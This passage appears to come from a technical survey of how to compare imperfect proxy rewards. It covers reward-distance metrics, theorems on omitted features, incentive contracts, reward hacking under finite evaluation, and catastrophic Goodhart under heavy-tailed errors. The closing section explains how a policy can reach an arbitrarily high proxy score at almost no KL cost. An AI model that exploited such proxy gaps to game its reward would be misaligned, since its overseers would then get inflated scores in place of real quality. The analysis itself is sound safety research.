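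For example, switching from the second weekly plan to the first is the change d = (−0.1, 1, −2), which raises the C score by 0.9 but lowers the B score by 0.1 and the true score by 1.1.

How often two proxies are comparable depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the wedge between R and B has some width, and half of all pairs of proxies with random directions are comparable. In three dimensions, the wedge is a flat slice, and a proxy with a random direction has zero probability of lying in it. Realistic problems have many more dimensions. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the number of dimensions spanned by the visit counts of the possible policies is the number of states times one less than the number of actions, so a world with 100 states and four actions has 300.

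The converse shows only that some environment reverses the order, which may not be the one the designer faces. If the robot can clean each room at most once and has no other constraints, maximising C cleans the attic and bedroom, while maximising B guarantees only that it cleans the attic. A designer who knows which options are available can therefore compare many proxies that have no fixed order across all environments.

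### Angles and Baker's distortion measure

The simplest number for ranking any two proxies is the angle between each proxy and the true reward, R. Its cosine is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths. For the three rooms, the angle to R is 19.5° for A, 35.3° for C and 54.7° for B. The angle never contradicts the mixing result, because any mixture of R and B lies between them and so is at least as close to R as B is. The angle also ranks pairs that the mixing result doesn't cover, but that ranking can be wrong for a particular choice. For example, it ranks C above B, although B selected the better weekly plan.

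The angle ranks proxies correctly when the options extend equally far in every direction from the starting point. An optimiser that can move a distance r goes straight in the direction of the proxy, and the true score rises by r times the length of R times the cosine of the angle. Moving one unit raises the true score by 1 with B, 1.41 with C and 1.63 with A. Real sets of options have edges and corners, which an optimiser has to follow once it reaches them. For small KL budgets, the reference policy determines the shape of the set of options, and correlation under that policy replaces the cosine.

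Karwowski and colleagues worked out what a limit on the angle guarantees without assuming a round set of options. They measure the angle after removing the parts of each reward that can't affect how it ranks policies. Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward lies within an angle θ (up to 90°) of the proxy. A move from one policy to another is then certain not to reduce the true return if

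gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved ≥ sin θ × length of the proxy,

where the distance is between the policies' visit counts. If the gain is any smaller, some reward within the angle θ falls. For C, with θ = 35.3°, the threshold is 0.82. Going from the second weekly plan to the first gains only 0.40 per unit of distance, so the test would flag the mistake. It would also flag B's move in the other direction, which gains 0.04 against the same threshold, even though that move is an improvement.

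Economists had already used the same angle in designing pay. An employer who can't observe everything an employee contributes has to base bonuses on a narrower measure, and the employee then neglects whatever the measure leaves out. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described such measures by two numbers, distortion and risk. Distortion depends on the angle between two arrows, one showing how much each task contributes to the firm's payoff and the other how much it contributes to the measure. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, summarises Baker's definition of the measure's quality as the cosine of that angle.

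Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that the square of this cosine is the share of the greatest possible surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of the effort) that a bonus on the measure can achieve. This holds when the employee is indifferent to risk, the cost of effort on each task is half the square of that effort, and effort on one task doesn't affect the cost of another. An owner who paid a human cleaner according to B would get a third of the greatest possible surplus, compared with two thirds for C and eight ninths for A.

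These shares assume that the employer sets the best bonus rate for each measure, so they compare proxies at well-chosen levels of pressure, not in the strong-optimisation limit. They also depend on the costs. In Budde's example, only one of two tasks has value but the measure rewards both equally, so the squared cosine is a half. If working on either task makes the other easier, the measure achieves three quarters of the surplus, because some work on the worthless task is efficient.

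Thiele found that the ranking of measures can change with the employee's abilities. For instance, paying only for the attic and paying only for the bedroom have the same cosine. If attic work is half as burdensome for the cleaner as work in either other room, the attic bonus achieves half the possible surplus and the bedroom bonus a quarter. The order reverses for a cleaner who finds the bedroom easier.

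### Distances with regret bounds

Reinforcement learning researchers wanted to evaluate a learned reward without training a policy on it, because training takes a lot of compute and can make a bad reward look good. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. In testing, the agent correctly goes to A. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the worst state for the user.

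EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures the distance between two reward functions. It first puts both into a standard form that removes potential shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that always favour the same policies, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

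Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from following the proxy's optimal policy is at most

16 × K × size of the true reward × EPIC distance ÷ (1 − γ),

where K is larger when the chosen distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies use. The distance itself doesn't depend on how the environment works, so one calculation can serve for environments that nobody has tested yet. The guarantee can be very loose, however. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a reward of typical size 1, K can be as high as 200, which makes the bound 32,000 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two policies' returns can differ by more than 20, so in that case the bound says nothing until the distance is below about 0.0006.

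A small EPIC distance implies low regret, but regret can also be low when the distance is large. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance, however large, could guarantee high regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same return, so regret is always zero.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, obtained bounds in both directions by fixing the environment. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric removes every difference between two rewards that can't affect the ranking of policies in that environment, rescales what remains to a common size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Otherwise it limits the worst loss from moving to a policy that the proxy scores at least as high:

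L × distance ≤ worst loss ÷ range of true returns ≤ U × distance.

L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment and the metric. The upper bound applies to any such move, including one between two policies that are far from optimal. But EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the agent's choices make little difference to its return.

Skalse and colleagues proved that any two measures with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, and concluded that they had given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards. But the constant factors can change which of two proxies looks closer to the true reward. For a robot that decides room by room, the angle between two rewards is a STARC metric, and so is the sum of their absolute differences after each reward is rescaled so that its entries sum to one. If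 the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the proxies [3, 1, 1] and [7, 1, 4] are at angles of 29.5° and 31.5° from it, so the first looks closer. Their summed differences are 0.53 and 0.50, so now the second looks closer.

If that robot can clean each room with any probability, the worst loss is 1.33 with the first proxy and 1.29 with the second, so here comparing angles ranks the proxies in the wrong order. Neither proxy does harm if the robot maximises it exactly, because both lead it to clean the whole house. The bounds guarantee that one proxy has a smaller worst loss than another only when U times its distance is less than L times the other's.

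The choice of metric also mattered in experiments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions, and measured how closely each metric tracked the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC metric that used the same method of rescaling and measuring. Other ways of rescaling and measuring raised the correlation for STARC to 0.87 and cut it for EPIC to 0.05.

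In a simulated robot arm, the distances between rewards had to be estimated by sampling, and noise inflated the estimates. A reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of 0.90 from it instead of zero. The order was still as expected, with the equivalent reward closest to the true one, followed by a reward with a second, less important target, then a random reward, and finally the true reward's opposite.

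Computing any of these distances requires the true reward or a good substitute. Developers more often have a reward model's average error on a set of human judgements, which is a much weaker guide. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret for a given environment and data distribution, but that any fixed level of error is compatible with high regret under some realistic distributions. This is because an average can hide large errors on rare behaviour. A model with an average error of 0.001 could have an error of 1,000 on behaviour that makes up a millionth of the data, and an optimiser can make that behaviour common. One reward model can therefore have a lower test error than another and still be more dangerous to optimise.

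### A parallel in school admissions

Market designers, who study the rules for allocating things such as school places, have faced the same choice between a partial order and a number. In *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, Pathak and Sönmez (2013) looked at why Chicago abandoned its admissions rule for selective high schools in 2009, after about 14,000 applicants had already submitted their preferences. Under the old rule, each school admitted applicants who had listed it first before it considered anyone else. An applicant who listed two popular schools could miss both, even if she would have got into the second by listing it alone. The new rule let applicants choose in order of their scores, but they could still list only four schools, so it also sometimes rewarded applicants for listing schools strategically.

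Pathak and Sönmez compared imperfect rules by the cases in which some applicant can gain by misreporting, where a case is a complete set of applicants' true preferences. They called one rule at least as manipulable as another if it is open to such gains in every case where the other is. By this standard, the old Chicago rule is at least as manipulable as any plausible alternative. Counting the cases would rank more pairs of rules, but this standard supports a stronger conclusion because it doesn't depend on how common each case is. Like the mixing result, it ranks two candidates only when the comparison holds without exception.

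Inclusion can also produce uninformative ties. In *Comparing School Choice and College Admission Mechanisms By Their Immunity to Strategic Admissions*, Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2020) observe that if every Chicago applicant prefers each of the five elite schools to all the others, somebody can always gain by misreporting under both the old rule and its replacement. The two rules then tie, much as nearly all proxies tie when the only test is whether they are hackable. They instead ask which schools each applicant could get into by misreporting. In their simplified version of Chicago, with 400 places at each school, only the 400 highest-scoring applicants had nothing to gain from misreporting under the old rule. The replacement raised that number to 1,600, and a further reform in 2010 that let applicants list six schools raised it to 2,400.

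## Proofs about what a proxy leaves out

Designers often leave something out of a proxy because they can't measure it. Covering more features makes a proxy safer if the optimiser can shift resources freely from any feature of the world to any other, and if the proxy correctly trades off the features it includes. When the optimiser has fewer options, covering more can make the proxy less safe. The cleaning robot, which could only choose between two fixed weekly plans, did worse when its proxy rewarded two rooms than when it rewarded only one.

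### A model of omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of features that the designer values. The true score and a cost function both rise with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. A robot gradually changes the initial state until the proxy score approaches its highest feasible value. The model assumes nothing else about the robot's route.

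Their first theorem is that, if the robot settles on a final state, every feature the proxy doesn't mention is at its minimum. If one of these features were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, then spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy does mention. That would raise the proxy score, so the robot could not have settled yet.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' limited attention means that the squares of these four features can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. In a simulation, the true score rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value. Using any other pair as the proxy also ended in a loss. If no feature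 can fall below zero, optimising the proxy ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a true score of 14.1. The best possible state has all four features at 5, for a true score of 20.

The proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources. That assumption can fail in practice. If users leave when well-being gets too low, ad revenue falls too, and a system that maximises revenue has a reason to keep well-being above its floor.

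### What full optimisation costs

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), works through a case with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The true score is x + y, and neither feature can go below zero. A state uses 2^x + 2^y units of resources and is feasible if that total is at most 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best state divides the resources equally, with both features at 3.32, for a true score of 6.64. A robot that maximises x alone drives y to zero. This still uses 2^0 = 1 unit of resources for y and leaves 19 for x, so x and the true score both end at log₂ 19, or 4.25.

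Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best feasible true score minus the final one. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting true score minus the final one, so a negative value means optimising the proxy was better than doing nothing.

| Start | Starting true score | Final true score | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
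| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

The robot that starts at (2, 2) still over-optimises. If it uses up the spare resources first, it raises x to 4 without changing y, and the true score rises to 6. After that it can raise x only by lowering y, and the true score drops to 4.25. The final score is higher than the starting score only because the robot started so low.

Ideal proxy loss also sets a limit on how much true score is worth giving up to find out the true objective and maximise it. In this example, the limit is 2.40. When two proxies start from the same state, both measures rank them in the same order, because each subtracts the final true score from a fixed number.

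### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found a condition under which leaving out any feature could do unlimited harm. The states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true score of at least u must form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set for every u. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either break that constraint or make the true score low. This set is defined without the floors. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, every omitted feature and every score u, there is a floor for that feature low enough that full optimisation ends with a true score no higher than u.

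Neth's example meets the condition. Neither feature can exceed log₂ 20 (about 4.32), so a state with a high true score can't have a very low value of either. If y's minimum is lowered to −10, maximising x gives a true score of about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the harm to diminishing returns. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the gain in true score per unit of resources spent on it. In Neth's example, sensitivity halves each time a feature rises by one. Once the robot has maximised x, with y at zero, a small amount of resources would raise the true score 19 times as much if spent on y instead of x.

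Neth also gives an example without diminishing returns. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true score is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to the true score. A robot that maximises y reaches a true score of 10 when x's floor is zero and 20 when it is −10, the best feasible score in each case. A robot that maximises x does worse as y's floor falls, scoring 5 when that floor is zero and −5 when it is −10. Without compactness, then, whether lower floors help or harm can depend on which feature the proxy measures.

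Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy goes wrong. Compactness implies only that the harm would be great if some floor were low enough, and the real floors may not be that low. The two-feature example meets the condition, yet the robot that starts at (2, 2) makes the world better.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible score. If no state can score below −100, the set of feasible states scoring at least −100 contains every feasible state, and it is unbounded because features can fall indefinitely when floors are ignored. For example, replacing x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that runs from 0 to 1 breaks the condition. But the order of the states and the robot's final state don't change, so a robot starting from (3, 3) still ends with a lower true score than it started with.

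### Neth's two conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires every feasible state with the highest true score to have at least one omitted feature above its floor. Full optimisation puts all the omitted features at their floors, so it can't reach any of these states, and the ideal proxy loss is positive.

Minimal Balance fails when increasing the omitted feature takes more value from the other features than it adds. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, the true score is x + 2y and both floors are zero. Raising x above zero lowers y so much that the true score falls, so the best state has x = 0. A robot that maximises y alone therefore reaches the best feasible true score, 7.17, even though the designer values x and the proxy omits it.

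*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Full optimisation must then end in a worse state than it started in. In the two-feature example, no state with y at zero scores more than 4.25, so the condition holds for a start at (3, 3) but fails for one at (2, 2).

Both conditions need less information about the true objective than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how the true objective orders states. Neth finds them plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department whose papers have some significance would probably do worse research if it minimised their significance, however many papers it published. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm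 it is meant to explain. Once the first theorem shows that the omitted features end up at their minimum values, the harm follows in one step, so the real dispute is whether the condition holds in a given case.

### Mentioning more features

Adding a third feature to Neth's first example lets us compare proxies that leave out different amounts. Let the true score be x + y + z, where 2^x + 2^y + 2^z is at most 20 and x, y and z are each at least zero.

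| Proxy | Final state | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| x + y + z | (2.74, 2.74, 2.74) | 8.21 |
| x + y | (3.25, 3.25, 0) | 6.50 |
| x | (4.17, 0, 0) | 4.17 |

From a start at (2, 2, 2), where the true score is 6, maximising x + y raises the true score, but maximising x lowers it. Actual Balance doesn't detect this harm because it tests one omitted feature at a time. A state with only y or only z at its floor can score 6.50, which is better than the start, so the harm arises only when both are at their floors.

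The order in the table is an example of a general rule. Suppose a wide proxy includes every feature in a narrow proxy, plus others. Suppose it also has the right trade-offs, meaning that its score for a state equals the true score whenever the features it omits are at their floors. Then fully optimising the wide proxy never leads to a lower true score than fully optimising the narrow one.

In the narrow proxy's final state, all the features that proxy omits are at their floors, and these include everything the wide proxy omits. This state's wide-proxy score therefore equals its true score. The same is true of the wide proxy's own final state, where the features it omits are also at their floors. Since the wide proxy's final state has the highest wide-proxy score of all feasible states, its true score must be at least as high as that of the narrow proxy's final state, whatever the narrow proxy's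 trade-offs.

This result depends on the assumption that lowering any omitted feature frees resources the optimiser can use elsewhere. Features missing from both proxies therefore end at the same level, so they can't affect the comparison. The cleaning robot couldn't move effort between rooms in this way, and its two proxies led to different amounts of kitchen cleaning, which neither rewarded.

The rule gives only a partial order. It ranks x + y above x, but it can't compare x + y with y + z, because each includes a feature that the other omits.

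A proxy can include every feature the designer values and still fail because it trades them off at the wrong rate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies proxies of this kind, which rise with every valued feature but weight the features wrongly. Its result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can rise without another falling. Some such proxy leads to a true score of η or less if and only if some state on the frontier scores that low. In the three-feature example, the worst states on the frontier have one feature at 4.17 and the others at zero. Optimising the proxy 18x + y + z leads to one of these states, so it does no better than optimising x alone, even though it includes all three features.

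A wider proxy can also do worse than a narrower one if its weights are wrong. Suppose the true score is 3x + y + z. Maximising x alone gives a true score of 12.5. Maximising x + 18y puts everything into y and gives 4.17, while maximising 3x + y, which has the right weights, gives 13.7.

### Lowering the floors

The general rule doesn't depend on where the floors are, so the two proxies keep their order even when both outcomes become arbitrarily bad. If all three floors in the x + y + z example drop from zero to −10, maximising x + y gives a true score of about −3.4 and maximising x gives about −15.7, while the best feasible true score is still 8.21. Each further unit the floors drop lowers the true score by about one point under the wider proxy and about two under the narrower one. If only z's floor drops, both true scores fall by the same amount, and the gap stays at about 2.4.

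Whether the difference still matters depends on the true objective. If the designer's true score is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y+z)), it can't fall below zero. With floors at −10, the wider proxy ends at 0.03 and the narrower one at almost zero. The wider proxy always scores higher, but with floors at −100 both scores are practically zero, so the designer would gain almost nothing by choosing it.

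### Choosing what to mention

Since a designer can't mention every feature, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked which ones to include. They showed that, for a small enough step, a proxy made of the most sensitive features improves the true score. This assumes the robot is *efficient*, meaning it lowers an omitted feature only when this lets it raise a mentioned one.

In Neth's two-feature example, suppose x starts at 4 and y at 2, which uses all the resources. Spending on y is four times as productive as spending on x. Maximising y first raises the true score from 6 to a peak of 6.64 and then lowers it, while maximising x lowers it from the start. In the strong-optimisation limit, the two proxies give the same true score because each leaves one feature at 4.25 and the other at zero. Sensitivity is therefore useful for ranking proxies under light optimisation, but it can't distinguish between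 these two in the limit.

The designer can avoid the limit by changing the proxy as the sensitivities change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best feasible state if the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive features and the robot holds all the others constant. Their proof also assumes that returns don't increase and costs don't flatten out. Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every feature and its effect on the true score, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Holding the omitted features constant also requires a way to detect when they change. Neth suggests a less demanding alternative, which is to stop when things start getting worse.

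### When no bonus is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, had already modelled omitted features in employment contracts. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics preferred a fixed salary to a bonus that ignored skills such as creative thinking.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total attention given. Even without a bonus, the worker willingly gives a certain amount of attention and divides it however the employer asks. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. If a job done without any care is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

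The reason is that any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care. Say the builder will work eight hours without a bonus, and the value of the job is the square root of the product of the hours spent on care and the hours spent on speed. If the builder is on a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for four hours of each and get a value of 4. With a bonus for speed, care drops to zero and so does the value. The homeowner therefore does best by offering no bonus for speed. But that works only because the builder will do useful work without one. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such default, since it does nothing except raise its proxy score.

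The conclusion changes if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. In a more general version of the model, where the teacher does some of both tasks and doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

value of measured task − value of unmeasured task × C₁₂/C₂₂,

where both values are for a small increase in effort. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task. If both values are 1, a ratio of ½ gives a bonus rate of 0.5, and a ratio of −½ gives 1.5. A test of basic skills is thus a better target if teaching those skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking than if the two compete for the teacher's energy.

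Another remedy is to make the worker bear the loss from neglecting what the measure omits. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, and so has a reason to protect it that a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack.

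### Ranking features by distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. They suppose that an output has many quality features and that the evaluation covers only some of them. The system divides a limited budget of effort among all the features, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if each feature had the weight

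λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, or (1 − λ)w if not.

Here w is the feature's weight in the true objective and r is its weight in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the true objective, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang define a feature's *distortion index* as its effective weight divided by w. Every uncovered feature has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest of any feature. Wang and Huang prove that an uncovered feature never gets more effort than it would under the true objective.

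A developer can use the index to find features that a system is likely to neglect, but not to decide which of two evaluations is safer, because it only ranks features within one evaluation. Suppose correctness, readability and security matter equally in a program, and the quality of each is the square root of the share of effort spent on it. Evaluation A gives correctness a weight of 3 and readability a weight of 1.2. Evaluation B gives correctness a weight of 1 and the other two no weight. The best possible total quality is 1.73.

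| Evaluation | True quality at λ = 0.5 | True quality as λ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| B | 1.63 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.5, security has an index of 0.5 under both evaluations, but B leads to better programs because its small weight disturbs the division of effort less. As λ approaches 1, uncovered features get almost no effort, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and A does better because it covers more. So the ranking of the two evaluations reverses as the system responds more strongly to them.

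The index can mislead even when it is used only to rank features. Wang and Huang claim that a covered feature gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. But under evaluation A at λ = 0.5, readability has an index of 1.1 and gets only 22 per cent of the effort instead of a third, because correctness, with an index of 2, gets 73 per cent. They also claim that a feature with a higher index gets more effort, but this holds only if the features have equal true weights, because a trivial feature can have a high index and still get little effort.

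### Coverage as tools multiply

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations will cover a shrinking share of what matters as AI systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality feature, such as whether the system uses it correctly. Many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. If every pair does, 10 tools produce 55 features and 100 tools produce 5,050. Five checks per tool would then cover 91 per cent of the features with 10 tools, but only 10 per cent with 100. In general, coverage tends to zero if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

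This result follows from the assumptions, but two of them are doubtful. The first is that a constant fraction of all pairs of tools interact. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of features grows in proportion to the number of tools, and an ordinary budget can cover them. The second is that every feature needs its own check. An end-to-end test of whether a task succeeded can reflect many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator. But their true objective is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the features, and a system that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly.

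They also conclude that distortion grows with the share of uncovered features, but they don't prove this, and it isn't true in general. Suppose quality is again the square root of effort and λ is close to 1. If an evaluation covers one of two equally important features, the system loses about 29 per cent of the best possible quality. If it covers one important feature and misses nine others, each with a tenth of its weight, the system loses only about 4 per cent, even though the evaluation misses 90 per cent of the features. A developer comparing evaluations therefore needs to consider how much the missing features matter, as well as how many there are.

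In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) turns the idea into software for examining reward models. The software tests how well a reward model separates good answers from bad ones on each quality feature, and gives the highest distortion scores to the features the model covers least, the reverse of Wang and Huang's index. Nadaf also proposes, but had not yet run, an experiment to test whether these scores predict reward hacking. A researcher would leave one feature out when training a reward model, compute the scores, train a language model against that reward model, and see whether the predicted feature is the one that gets worse.

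## Proofs about the size of a proxy's errors

A proxy may cover everything the designer wants and still measure it inaccurately. To study this, write each output's proxy score as its true score plus an error:

U = V + X.

Here U is the proxy score, V is the true score and X is the error, and all three vary across the outputs of the reference policy. This setup extends the simple model of regressional Goodhart to errors that aren't normally distributed or that depend on an output's quality. The gain in V from strong selection on U depends on how rare very large errors are and on whether good or bad outputs have the larger errors.

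### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s > 0. This means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Under a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, an error above 4 standard deviations has less than a 1 per cent chance of being above 5. Under a power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ (for x of at least 1), which is heavy-tailed, an error above 4 has a 51 per cent chance of being above 5, and an error above 40 has a 93 per cent chance of being above 41. The exponential distribution lies on the boundary, because an error above x has the same chance of being above x + 1 however large x is, and it counts as light-tailed.

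Suppose half of a language model's programs work, with V = 1 for a working program and V = 0 for a broken one. Suppose also that the proxy's errors don't depend on V. The table gives the percentage of working programs among those with a proxy score of at least t.

| Error | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87 | 99 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
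| Power law, 1/x³ | 89 | 66 | 58 | 51 |

A broken program needs an error of at least t to pass, while a working one needs an error of only t − 1. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error becomes much rarer than the smaller one as t grows, so the share of broken programs among those selected falls toward zero. If errors follow a power law, the two become almost equally likely, and the selected programs end up no better than the model's programs without selection.

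In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved that best-of-n sampling has the same three limits whenever the true score has a bounded range and the error is independent of it. As n grows, the expected true score approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, reaches a plateau if they are exponential-type, and returns to the starting average if they are heavy-tailed.

### Independent errors that preserve the ranking

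If V and X are independent and normal with mean zero, an output with proxy score u has an expected true score of

u × Var(V) ÷ [Var(V) + Var(X)].

If true scores have a variance of 1, each extra unit of proxy score raises the expected true score by 0.8 when the proxy's error variance is 0.25, and by 0.2 when it is 4. The gap is smaller if both proxies keep the same share of outputs, because the noisier one produces higher proxy scores. Keeping the top 1 per cent gives expected true scores of 2.38 and 1.19, and keeping the top millionth gives 4.43 and 2.21. The more accurate proxy gives twice the expected true score at every level of selection.

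If errors are exponentially distributed, a proxy with smaller errors can remain better than one with larger errors even after stricter selection has stopped helping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works out the case of a true score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the selection threshold passes 1, raising it further doesn't change the expected true score, which stays at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 if the average error is 1.

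Kwa and colleagues proved a more general result for selection by threshold. Suppose the error X is independent of the true score V, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit. Then the expected true score grows without bound as the threshold rises. The proof compares outputs worth less than some value c with outputs worth more than c + 1. The worse ones need at least one more unit of error to pass, and the chance of that extra unit tends to zero as the threshold rises. The worse ones therefore become a vanishing share of the outputs that pass, whatever c is.

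They have a similar theorem for training with a KL penalty, in which V grows without bound as the penalty weight β shrinks. Its formal statement omits the independence assumption, but their discussion makes clear that the theorem needs it. The reason it works is simple. The factor exp(U/β), by which the optimal policy reweights each output, equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V at all, and V improves exactly as it would if the designer had used the true objective with the same β. (The tails must be lighter than any exponential. Otherwise the penalised objective has no finite maximum once β is small enough.)

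The noise still lowers the expected true score, because part of the policy's KL divergence goes into selecting for errors. With normal distributions and a KL limit of 8 nats, the expected true score is 3.58 for the proxy with error variance 0.25 and 1.79 for the one with error variance 4, the same two-to-one ratio as before.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the tie

For heavy-tailed errors, the threshold theorem has the opposite conclusion, that the expected true score returns to its starting average as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that X is independent of V and *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and that V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor.

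This happens because the tail of X is nearly flat far out. If P(X > x) = 1/x³ and the threshold is 1,000, an output worth 2 is only 0.6 per cent more likely to pass than an output worth 0. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and the threshold is just 10, the output worth 2 is about 80 million times more likely to pass.

The condition about a linear factor is needed because rare outputs with very high true scores can raise the average a lot. Suppose P(X > t) falls as 1/t² for the error X, and P(V > t) falls as 1/t^2.5 for the true score V. A very high true score is rarer than a very large error by a factor of √t, but its value is about t, so it adds about √t to the expected true score. The average therefore rises without limit, even though nearly all the selected outputs are there because of error. If the true score has the heavier tail, strong selection works very well even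 when the errors are also heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law* shows that when both follow power laws and the true score has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and true score among the top outputs approaches 1.

If the true score has a light tail, strong optimisation of any proxy with independent heavy-tailed errors brings the expected true score to the same limit. In the earlier example of programs with power-law errors, a second proxy with errors a tenth as large would therefore lead to the same limit as the first.

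| Share of outputs kept | Working programs, original errors | Working programs, errors a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 65% | 98% |
| Top millionth | 51% | 57% |
| Top billionth | 50% | 51% |

The better proxy never falls behind, but eventually there is almost nothing to gain from choosing it.

How soon this happens depends on how heavy the tails of the errors are. In Student's t distribution, the tails get lighter as the parameter ν increases. Gui and colleagues show that for errors with this distribution, the return to the average goes as n^(−1/ν), where n is the number of samples, so it is slower for larger ν. At n = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. Reaching 0.08 with ν = 30 would take about 3 × 10³² samples, so in practice that proxy is safe from this failure, although both proxies return to the average in the limit.

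"Catastrophic" here means only that all the optimisation was wasted. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the online post that preceded the paper, points out that selection with independent errors can't leave the expected true score below its starting average, because a higher V never makes an output less likely to pass.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues' best-known theorem shows that if the proxy scores of the reference policy's outputs have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The theorem doesn't assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true objective.

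The construction picks a high score t and raises the probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain. The other outputs keep their probabilities relative to one another. If P(U > t) = 1/t³ under the reference policy, outputs scoring above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy that produces them once in 10,000 attempts raises the average proxy score by about 150 and has a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. If the new policy produces outputs scoring above a billion once in ten million attempts, the gain is the same but the divergence falls to about 0.0000045 nats.

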